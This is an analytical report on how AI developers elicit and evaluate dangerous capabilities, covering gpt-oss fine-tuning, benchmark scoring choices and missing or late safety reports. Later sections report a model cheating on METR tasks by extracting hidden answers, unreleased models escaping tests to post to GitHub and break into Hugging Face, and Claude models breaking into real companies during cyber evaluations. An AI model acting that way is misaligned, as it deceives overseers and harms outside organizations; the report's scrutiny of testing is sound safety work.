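Refusals can hide an ability completely. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests, but it is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and retrain it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave the model long-form questions about biological threats, on which human experts score roughly 20%. The version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. The model scored above the experts after OpenAI trained out the refusals and trained it further in biology. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, treats it as a fault to publish only results from models with safeguards on.

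A model may also fail for trivial reasons, such as giving up early, putting a correct answer in the wrong format or lacking a tool that any real user would have. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that rates AI companies on safety, collected several cases of weak elicitation in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025). In one, Meta tested a model on cyberattack tasks and ruled out dangerous ability. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown that.

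The number of attempts matters because attackers can often try again. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on a single attempt would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Real attempts are less independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Wallace and colleagues account for this by replacing the exponent *k* with *k*^α, where a lower α means that the attempts resemble each other more. With an illustrative α of 0.5, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 28%.

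Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, according to Stein-Perlman. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Extra attempts help most when the user can recognise a good one. A hacker can see whether a break-in worked, but a novice in a laboratory may not know which of ten answers to trust.

More computing time during a test sometimes helps too. OpenAI had several copies of gpt-oss answer the same biology questions and took the most common answer, but this did not raise the score. Further training costs more, but it can remove refusals, improve a model's use of tools and add specialised knowledge. A test without it may therefore miss capabilities that a well-funded attacker could get from the model.

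Even with the model's effort held constant, the design of the test can hide an improvement. When OpenAI gave o3 a virology test that required picking one correct answer, it scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit behind the test, later required both models to pick every correct answer. On this harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) report in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* The easier format could probably no longer show a difference between the two models.

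Someone also has to choose the pass mark. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two human scores for a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge. An expert at the 80th percentile scores 63%, and the answers that experts most often choose score 80%. Every model in the comparison scored above 63%, but none scored above 80%. A developer could use the same results to say that its model exceeds expert level or falls short of it.

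### Why a low score sets only a lower bound

OpenAI's framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) takes the same view of every developer's evaluations. *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes slightly further, arguing that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation describes the test set-up rather than the model.

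The idea predates both papers. According to *Frontier Lag*, the evaluation group Apollo Research observed in 2024 that models which fail without tools often succeed with them. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) included adequate elicitation among the assumptions that regulators should make developers state and defend. They thought developers could not yet defend many of those assumptions well. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* cites 2025 work by Hofstätter and colleagues and by Donoway and colleagues to support the claim that outsiders can exceed a developer's result.

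The usual way of running benchmarks makes the problem worse. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks measures average performance well, but a safety case needs the best performance a determined user could get. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent may stop at a CAPTCHA or a broken server, obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. A determined user would clear the obstacle and continue.

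The lower bound also holds only if the score is genuine, so a careful tester has to try harder to draw out the model's abilities while making sure it hasn't memorised the answers and can't look them up.

### How OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be dangerous

Once people have copies of an open-weight model, the developer can't monitor their requests or withdraw the model. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed appeared after its release, according to CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Earlier developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence of how safe a model is when attackers can retrain it.

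Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI instead tried to produce the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that a capable attacker could make. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but couldn't build one as good from scratch. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful answers, on the same internal systems OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

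The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, with extra practice in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where it lagged furthest behind human experts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. The model could use a browser, but the researchers blocked sites that published solutions. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's framework, because they thought the model was far from the threshold and a little more training would make little difference.

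The main biology tests were mostly harmless stand-ins for steps that someone making a weapon might find difficult.

| Test | What the model has to do | Human comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long-form questions on the stages of a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on hands-on experience | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (most common expert answers) | Between the two |
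| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished procedure written by an expert | 36.4% | Below |

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 without refusals. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge and scored lower on the other biology tests in the table. On further tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. The study used a slightly earlier version of gpt-oss than the one released. In the model card, which covers the release version, o3 also ranks first on Tacit Knowledge, so the one-point lead probably means nothing.

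Training helped much less in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model could break through any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on successful examples and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, but no extra method added more than four points. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be feasible for an attacker searching public code for flaws, but probably not for one trying to stay hidden on a live system. Many failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which OpenAI had already trained the model to avoid.

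### What the study could and couldn't rule out

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, and OpenAI released the weights. This conclusion rests on stronger evidence than an ordinary test of the public version would have provided. Although OpenAI had an interest in a low score, it put considerable effort into getting a high one and described its methods in enough detail for outsiders to criticise them.

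The comparison with other open models supports the narrower claim that the release added little to what people could already download. OpenAI did not fine-tune those models, so its results probably overstate gpt-oss's lead over them, which makes this part of the argument cautious. However, Wallace and colleagues warn that successive releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

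OpenAI based its claim that gpt-oss was below the High threshold in absolute terms on a comparison with o3, which it had already placed below High. This was a weak basis, because by the time of the study OpenAI was treating its newer ChatGPT agent as High in biology, and critics had asked why o3 itself was not. If OpenAI had classified o3 too leniently, even careful testing of gpt-oss against o3 would repeat the mistake.

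The researchers list other limits, including small training sets, simple software around the model, and tests that were mostly proxies for parts of an attack. Someone might also retrain gpt-oss on the dangerous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. One result suggests this would not bring easy gains, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model with similar general ability whose training data had not been filtered in the same way. The study also covered only one model, and press reports have accused OpenAI of skipping tests on fine-tuned versions of others.

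### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI invited METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method before release. It gave them a draft, an hour with the researchers and unpublished details of the training data. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they marked as urgent. METR (2025) explains that OpenAI accepted only proposals it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

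In response to the review, OpenAI fixed a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' ability and ran every model again. It also added training on similar material and built TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures are not available online. Some of these changes pushed measured ability down and others pushed it up, as one would hope from a review meant to make the tests accurate.

OpenAI declined to rerun all the tests with best-of-N scaffolding because it had tried this on some of them and expected little gain. It also kept ProtocolQA in its criteria despite a recommendation to drop it as a poor match for real laboratory work, arguing that the test gave a unique safety signal.

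OpenAI largely left unanswered METR's most important question, which was what results would make it classify a model as High. It replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not give METR the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them. A threshold fixed in advance does limit a company's freedom to reinterpret a result, but outsiders can't tell whether the company kept to a threshold it never showed them.

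OpenAI also reviewed METR's account before publication. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions stayed the same.

### Rule-outs without a stated reason

Two months before the gpt-oss study, Stein-Perlman made a similar complaint about reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He argued that the companies published results, often strong ones, and then declared the models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

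OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Its o3 model had matched or beaten human experts on most of the biology tests, and Stein-Perlman could find no explanation of why OpenAI still considered it below the threshold. According to METR's later account of the gpt-oss review, o3 was above the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. OpenAI's conclusion that o3 was below the threshold may have depended on that one test, but a reader of its report in June could not have known this.

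Google DeepMind ruled out dangerous abilities in Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model did not yet "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". It published results from six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Reed and colleagues added human scores from other sources and found that the model beat experts on three of the tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. One of these comparisons favors the model, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test. Still, the results look much less reassuring with the human scores than they did in DeepMind's presentation.

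Anthropic had decided that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its biology threshold while the stronger Claude Opus 4 might not be. Stein-Perlman objects that being weaker than Opus 4 doesn't make a model safe, and that Anthropic mostly did not say which tests the decision depended on. He also noticed that when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it called one biology test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic did not repeat or withdraw that warning in its report on the Claude 4 models.

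His evidence about elicitation is more mixed. On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from an older Claude model, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable, and Stein-Perlman concedes that there might be a good reason for the gap but thinks Anthropic should give it. He also calls his examples cherry-picked, because the companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. The examples show that large gaps occur, but they don't support his broader claim that reported abilities are generally well below the true ones.

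Reed and colleagues more systematically checked the chemistry and biology tests in three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against the STREAM standard. No report gave full details of its elicitation or specified concrete results that would have overturned its conclusion. These were among the most detailed reports of the time, and the standard did not exist when the companies wrote them. Stein-Perlman notes that Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber threats but published no results. Critics can examine the other three companies' reasoning because those companies published more than most.

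### Replies, and the reports of 2026

None of the three companies replied under its own name in the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post, but one commenter defended them. The commenter argued that current tests demand little long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model can do very well on them and still be of limited use in a real project, and companies are therefore right to set very high pass marks. This argument is reasonable and would justify ruling out dangerous capabilities despite expert-level scores, but a company that relies on it should say so and set the mark before it sees the results.

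Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee giving his own views, responded elsewhere to a related accusation. He wrote that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against its next set of thresholds before release and described all the evaluations in the system card. That answers a claim that Anthropic skipped the tests, but not Stein-Perlman's complaint about the step from the results to the conclusion.

Stein-Perlman's follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), reports that by August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's company xAI all said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities and that they were now relying on safeguards. For those models, the quality of the tests meant to rule out such abilities no longer mattered much. Stein-Perlman turned to criticizing the safeguards, some of which he found opaque or implausible.

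Documents from 2026 show that testers gained better access. In April, SecureBio tested two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological content filter turned off. The model exceeded every expert score on the knowledge tests, but results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explains that reaching its Critical level in cybersecurity means the model can find unknown flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

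That explanation accompanies a finding that a model is dangerous, which the company has less need to justify. Improvement is harder to see in how companies justify a finding that a model is not dangerous. Anthropic's decision in February that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its AI research threshold rested mainly on the staff survey. In a related criticism, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that tests of whether models could act covertly are weak, partly because testers plausibly under-elicit the models.

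### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

Even when an independent tester uses a fixed method, the result can depend on one scoring choice. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

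The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In others it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) gives three estimates, one for each way of treating these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
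|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which suits a measure of honest programming but can understate a model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut may also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting the shortcuts as successes credits the model with work it never did, and the resulting estimate of 270 hours is far longer than any task in the set. If METR discards the attempts, it loses all its data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval stretches to more than five years of full-time work.

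METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It adds that the wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so a tester could change the score without changing the scoring rule. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it. The conclusion may well be right, but it depended partly on data from the developer, which also had to approve the report before publication.

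### How much better elicitation can a safety margin absorb?

Suppose a developer promises to act if a model scores 50% or more on a biology test, and the model scores 35%. The developer rules out the dangerous ability and releases the model. Six months later, someone finds a better way to elicit the ability, which raises the score by 20 points to 55%. The developer should therefore have acted before release, even though the first test was honest. The developer's conclusion would have held if the gain had been less than 15 points.

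Whether the public was in danger depends on the score at which a model becomes dangerous. If that score is 70%, the safety margin is 20 points, and the model is 15 points below the danger level. If it is 52%, the margin is only two points, and people have been using a dangerous model for six months. In general, a developer that expects later elicitation to raise the score by up to *g* points, and thinks danger begins at a score of *D*, should act once a model scores *D* − *g*. If *D* is 70 and *g* is 20, it should act at 50.

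This creates an ambiguity that a developer can exploit. If it set the 50% threshold as an early warning that already allows for better elicitation, a later score of 55% doesn't show that it should have acted, because the threshold already accounted for such an increase. If the commitment refers to the model's full ability, 55% exceeds the threshold. A developer that hasn't said which it means can decide after seeing the later result, and it will have a commercial reason to prefer the first reading.

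Random error also reduces the margin. If the test has 100 questions, a score of 35% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 44%. At the top of that range, six more points would bring the model to the action line. The four-point gains OpenAI found in its extra cybersecurity work would not be enough, but a gain like the one Google DeepMind found by allowing more attempts would be many times larger than needed. The size of a gain on one test is an imperfect guide to its size on another, so a developer needs some evidence about *g* for its own test. The easiest way to get it is to try a few stronger methods and see how much the score changes.

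### When modest elicitation is enough

Weak elicitation is not a problem if the test shows that a model is over the threshold, since more effort could only confirm the finding. It is also fairly harmless if the developer will apply the safeguards regardless of the result. The developer would still need a thorough test for the next threshold up.

A developer can also defend a modest effort when a wide gap remains and there is evidence that stronger methods don't close it. Without hints, gpt-oss failed all the simulated network attacks, and several extra methods barely moved its scores on the easier challenges. Another month of work on those tests would probably have been a poor use of the researchers' time. An equally modest effort would have been hard to defend for biology, where the model scored close to or above experts on some tests.

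The other good defence is that no realistic attacker could elicit more from the model than the developer did. This defence is stronger for a closed model, because customers can't freely retrain it and the developer can watch for misuse and test again. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* therefore calls for elicitation testing before release when the developer will have no control afterwards, as with open weights. For all models, it calls for developers to publish the result as a lower bound and disclose the test conditions. But the defence can stop being true, because methods that only a leading laboratory can use today may be available to many others next year, and anyone who steals a closed model's weights can retrain it like an open one. The European Union's Code of Practice has also brought elicitation into the law, so the developer may no longer be the only one to decide how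 much elicitation is enough.

Developers can also test a model in depth on a limited budget. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* recommends giving agents a small number of long, realistic tasks, with a person available to remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. A few trials can't give a reliable average, but a single success is enough to show that a model can do something its developer was about to rule out.

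## Short, late and missing tests at AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Even a few long, realistic trials take time. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. Its eight sources were OpenAI staff and outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, a much stronger model that OpenAI was about to release. One tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* called this "reckless" and thought the company should be getting more cautious.

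OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A spokesperson later told the newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI's practices were rigorous and that the account of reduced testing was unfair. The claim about automation is plausible, because software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But some dangers emerge only after people have worked with a model for a while. According to TechBriefly, testers found some of GPT-4's dangers two months into six months of testing, and a test lasting a few days would probably have missed them.

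OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* describes evaluations in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group placed both models below the High threshold in all three areas. The dispute is over how much testers could have found in the time they had. That is hard to judge from the length of the testing period alone, without knowing how many hours experts spent on the work.

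The newspaper's claim about fine-tuning is easier to check. OpenAI had committed to training its models further on specialised data to see how much they could then help with, for example, making a biological weapon. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's report on o3-mini mentions that GPT-4o could solve one biological task after fine-tuning, but gives no such result for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it documents its methods openly.

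On 15 April, four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, criticised it for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, according to Fortune (2025). He accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were needed. In remarks quoted by CyberScoop, he said that removing a commitment was better than keeping it and not following it, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed off. OpenAI probably did not rewrite the framework in response to the report in so short a time. But if the report was right, the company had released several models without meeting the commitment and then dropped it. Lack of skill probably does not explain the missing tests, since OpenAI ran a thorough test of this kind on gpt-oss four months later.

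The sources also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, and then released later versions. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Its system card for o1, an earlier reasoning model, describes one such case (reproduced in *Scope of testing*). OpenAI tested a near-final version, improved how well it followed instructions and formats, and decided that the earlier results still applied. Such a decision is sound if the later training adds less ability than the safety margin allows.

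### Three releases and their reports

A developer that releases a model without a safety report may have skipped the tests, in which case it doesn't know whether its safety commitment applies. Or it may have run the tests without publishing the results, in which case it knows whether the commitment applies but outsiders can't check its decision. Critics accused three companies of failing to report on new models in 2025, and the evidence about testing differs in each case.

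At the White House in July 2023, several leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. The reports should cover dangerous-capability evaluations as far as a company could responsibly disclose them, according to the text quoted in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). At the Seoul summit in May 2024, OpenAI, Google and xAI promised to be transparent about their models' capabilities and risk assessments, except where the information would increase risk or was too commercially sensitive. The passages Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline for publication.

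OpenAI launched **GPT-4.1** for software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card and did not plan to publish one. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI argued that o3 and o4-mini outperformed it on many benchmarks. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT in May, it also argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new "modalities or ways of interacting" (*OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*).

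The White House promise covered only models beyond the state of the art, so OpenAI probably kept to its wording. But OpenAI's explanation dealt with the report and left open whether it had tested GPT-4.1 for dangerous abilities. It could have reasoned that if o3 was below the High threshold, the weaker GPT-4.1 must be too. That follows if o3 is also stronger at the dangerous tasks and if OpenAI had judged o3 correctly, which critics disputed. Outsiders couldn't check this reasoning when GPT-4.1 came out, because OpenAI had not yet published o3's system card.

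Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so the White House promise almost certainly applied. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the documentation "meager". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that a separate report on dangerous-capability evaluations was "coming soon".

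A longer technical report followed in late June, and *Gemini v2.5技术报告英中对照版* (2025) reprints it with a Chinese translation. In the report, Google describes evaluations covering weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment (a model hiding its aims from its developers). Google concluded that the model had not reached any of the company's critical capability levels.

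Google treated the delay as a scheduling matter. It publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage, according to Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, and it called the charge of broken commitments "inaccurate". In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing it of a breach of trust. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that they wanted the company to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model. Google replied that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had checked Gemini 2.5. Google seems to have tested the model before launch and published the results late, although the evidence that the tests came before the launch is mainly Google's own statement.

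xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report. It had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones. The company did not answer questions about whether a report existed (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered whether the results would seem to call for additional safeguards.

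xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card*, published on 20 August 2025, reports tests with the safeguards removed. The version for software developers scored 60% on a virology test, against 22.1% for human experts, and 47% on finding errors in laboratory procedures, against 38.4% for experts. The company named biology as its area of highest concern and put filters against biological and chemical weapons requests on all its products. It did not evaluate radiological or nuclear abilities, arguing that governments already restrict the necessary information and materials. Readers can at least dispute this argument because xAI published it.

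The card gives no dates for the tests or the filters. If xAI had run the tests and added the filters by launch, it was late only in publishing. If it added the filters in August, the public had access for more than a month to a model with expert-level biology scores and weaker protection. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical LessWrong post, says the company published its final safety framework around the same time as the card. By September, xAI had changed its practice. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes evaluations of a near-final version before that model's release.

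### How a label can remove the need for a test

OpenAI and Google each used a model's classification to justify how they reported on it. A developer can use the same kind of label to decide that a model needs no new test, or only a smaller one. OpenAI presented GPT-5.1 as the next iteration of GPT-5, and its *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) supplemented the earlier system card instead of replacing it. Google DeepMind explains in a footnote to its list of model cards that it released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only".

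A developer can still test a model that it says is not at the frontier. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 "does not advance our capability frontier", yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes tests of its risk in several areas. A developer can reasonably save effort by relying on results from a stronger model it has already tested. But the comparison has to cover the relevant abilities, because a model that is weaker overall can still be better at one dangerous task. GPT-4.1, for instance, beat some of OpenAI's existing models at programming.

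Whether a model needs testing also depends on which earlier model the developer compares it with. Suppose a developer runs its full tests only when a model has at least four times the effective compute of an earlier one. After fully testing one model, it releases three more, each with three times the effective compute of its predecessor. If the developer compares each model with the one just before it, none of the three needs a test, although the third has 27 times the effective compute of the last model it tested. If it compares them with the last fully tested model, as Anthropic's 2025 policy required, the second needs a test because it has nine times that model's effective compute.

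Exempting experimental models creates a different problem, because "experimental" describes the developer's plans for a model, and a person seeking help with a weapon gets the same answers from a preview as from a finished product. The British lawmakers' definition of deployment would remove this exemption by starting the obligation when the public gets access.

That definition would still leave out models that only the developer's own staff can use. Several safety frameworks tie their tests or safeguards to outside release, and a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. In principle, a company could leave both a public model and a stronger internal one untested, exempting the public model because the stronger one exists and the internal model because the public can't use it.

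### Unreleased models can harm outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents involving systems that the public could not use. In one, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. In the other, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails and a more capable unreleased model escaped from a cybersecurity test. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

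These models harmed outsiders, or could have, before a test tied to public release would have been due. Transformer describes other risks of internal use, such as an employee misusing an unrestricted model or a thief copying it. Developers also use these models to write code and help build their successors, so a flaw in one model could affect the next.

The Hugging Face break-in happened during a dangerous-capability test, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI had avoided testing. In the GitHub case, OpenAI withdrew the model and improved the safeguards before returning it to internal use, though no law required this. But it disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and in the meantime it celebrated the same model's mathematical achievements without mentioning the misbehaviour.

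Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said at a briefing in September 2026 that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that the evaluations companies publish may not represent how they use the models. He also linked weak testing and missing safeguards to some of the recent incidents, but didn't name a case (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). His remarks are a reason to ask each developer what it tests before internal use, but they don't show how common the problem is.

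OpenAI had begun to assess at least one such model, the still unreleased Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company wanted stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect next year, require large developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use. But according to Transformer, neither law sets a minimum standard for safety practices.

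### When the test itself is dangerous

A developer has a good reason not to run a test that could hurt someone. Cybersecurity evaluations carry this risk because the tester instructs a model to attack something. Testers also switch off the filters and monitoring used on public models to get an informative score, so an accident would do more harm.

After OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the details:

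- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour.
- An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

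The two organizations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed, so such accidents can evidently go undetected for months.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review. The pause was brief for internal evaluations but lasted several weeks for external evaluations of unreleased models. During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk internal tests into stronger isolation. Outside testers had to commit to new practices, such as checking before every evaluation that the environment is sealed and telling the model which systems it may attack. Both kinds were running again by 31 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment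 and security efforts* (2026).

### Telling a justified halt from avoidance

A developer that wanted to avoid a finding could also say that its tests were too dangerous to run. Outsiders can judge such a claim by asking whether the developer has given a reason they can check, when testing will resume, and whether the developer releases the model without the test results.

Anthropic gave a specific reason for its halt. The affected organizations and Irregular could contradict its account if it were false, and the company was discussing an independent review with METR. By contrast, OpenAI and Google didn't cite any danger from testing when they explained their missing or late reports in 2025, and xAI gave no explanation at launch.

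Anthropic did not set an end date for the halt when it disclosed the incidents on 30 July. A date would have been hard to choose before it knew what repairs the tests needed, and resuming too early could have harmed someone else. The halt lasted less than six weeks. A developer in this position can instead publish its conditions for resuming, but it should also set a date for reporting progress, because otherwise it could keep extending the halt to make more repairs.

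The question about release matters most, because delaying tests adds little risk to the public if the model stays contained. Anthropic published the system card for its new model Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, the day after the halt began. The card contains results from five evaluations of cyber capabilities, as the blogger onyxdigital points out in *It was in the system card*. Those tests almost certainly took place before the halt, so Anthropic had results from cyber tests when it released Opus 5. The company also judged the model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already released.

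If a developer can't test a model safely, it can still apply the stricter safeguards by default, as Anthropic's 2025 policy required. The danger of a test is sometimes evidence of the model's skill, since a developer that fears its model will defeat a well-built sandbox already suspects that the model is quite capable. Anthropic's incidents are weaker evidence of skill, because people had left the internet connection open and the models got in through weak passwords and other basic flaws.

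## OpenAI's declared thresholds and the dispute over California's SB 53

OpenAI has announced several times that one of its models had reached, or might have reached, a capability threshold. In at least one case, the test results were mixed enough that OpenAI could have argued the model had not reached it. Over the same period, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, twice accused OpenAI of breaking a new California law by leaving out safeguards or assessments it had promised.

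### Biology in 2025, cybersecurity in 2026

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. As a precaution, the company treated it as High in biology, a rating no earlier OpenAI release had. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy document from May 2026, explains that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, "even in the absence of direct evidence".

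OpenAI has since applied the same default in biology, and it makes a difference. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company's models still did worse than experts at finding errors in published laboratory procedures, but better than the median expert on virology questions. OpenAI had similarly mixed results in April 2025, when it decided that o3 was below High. OpenAI also counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so refusals can't hide an ability.

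The new safeguards for ChatGPT agent included a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier flags conversations on the sensitive topic and a second model determines whether the user may see the answer. Any such filter blocks some harmless questions, so part of the burden probably falls on the people who ask them. But OpenAI has reused these safeguards for the GPT-5 models, so each later High rating in biology has probably been much less of a burden on the company than the first.

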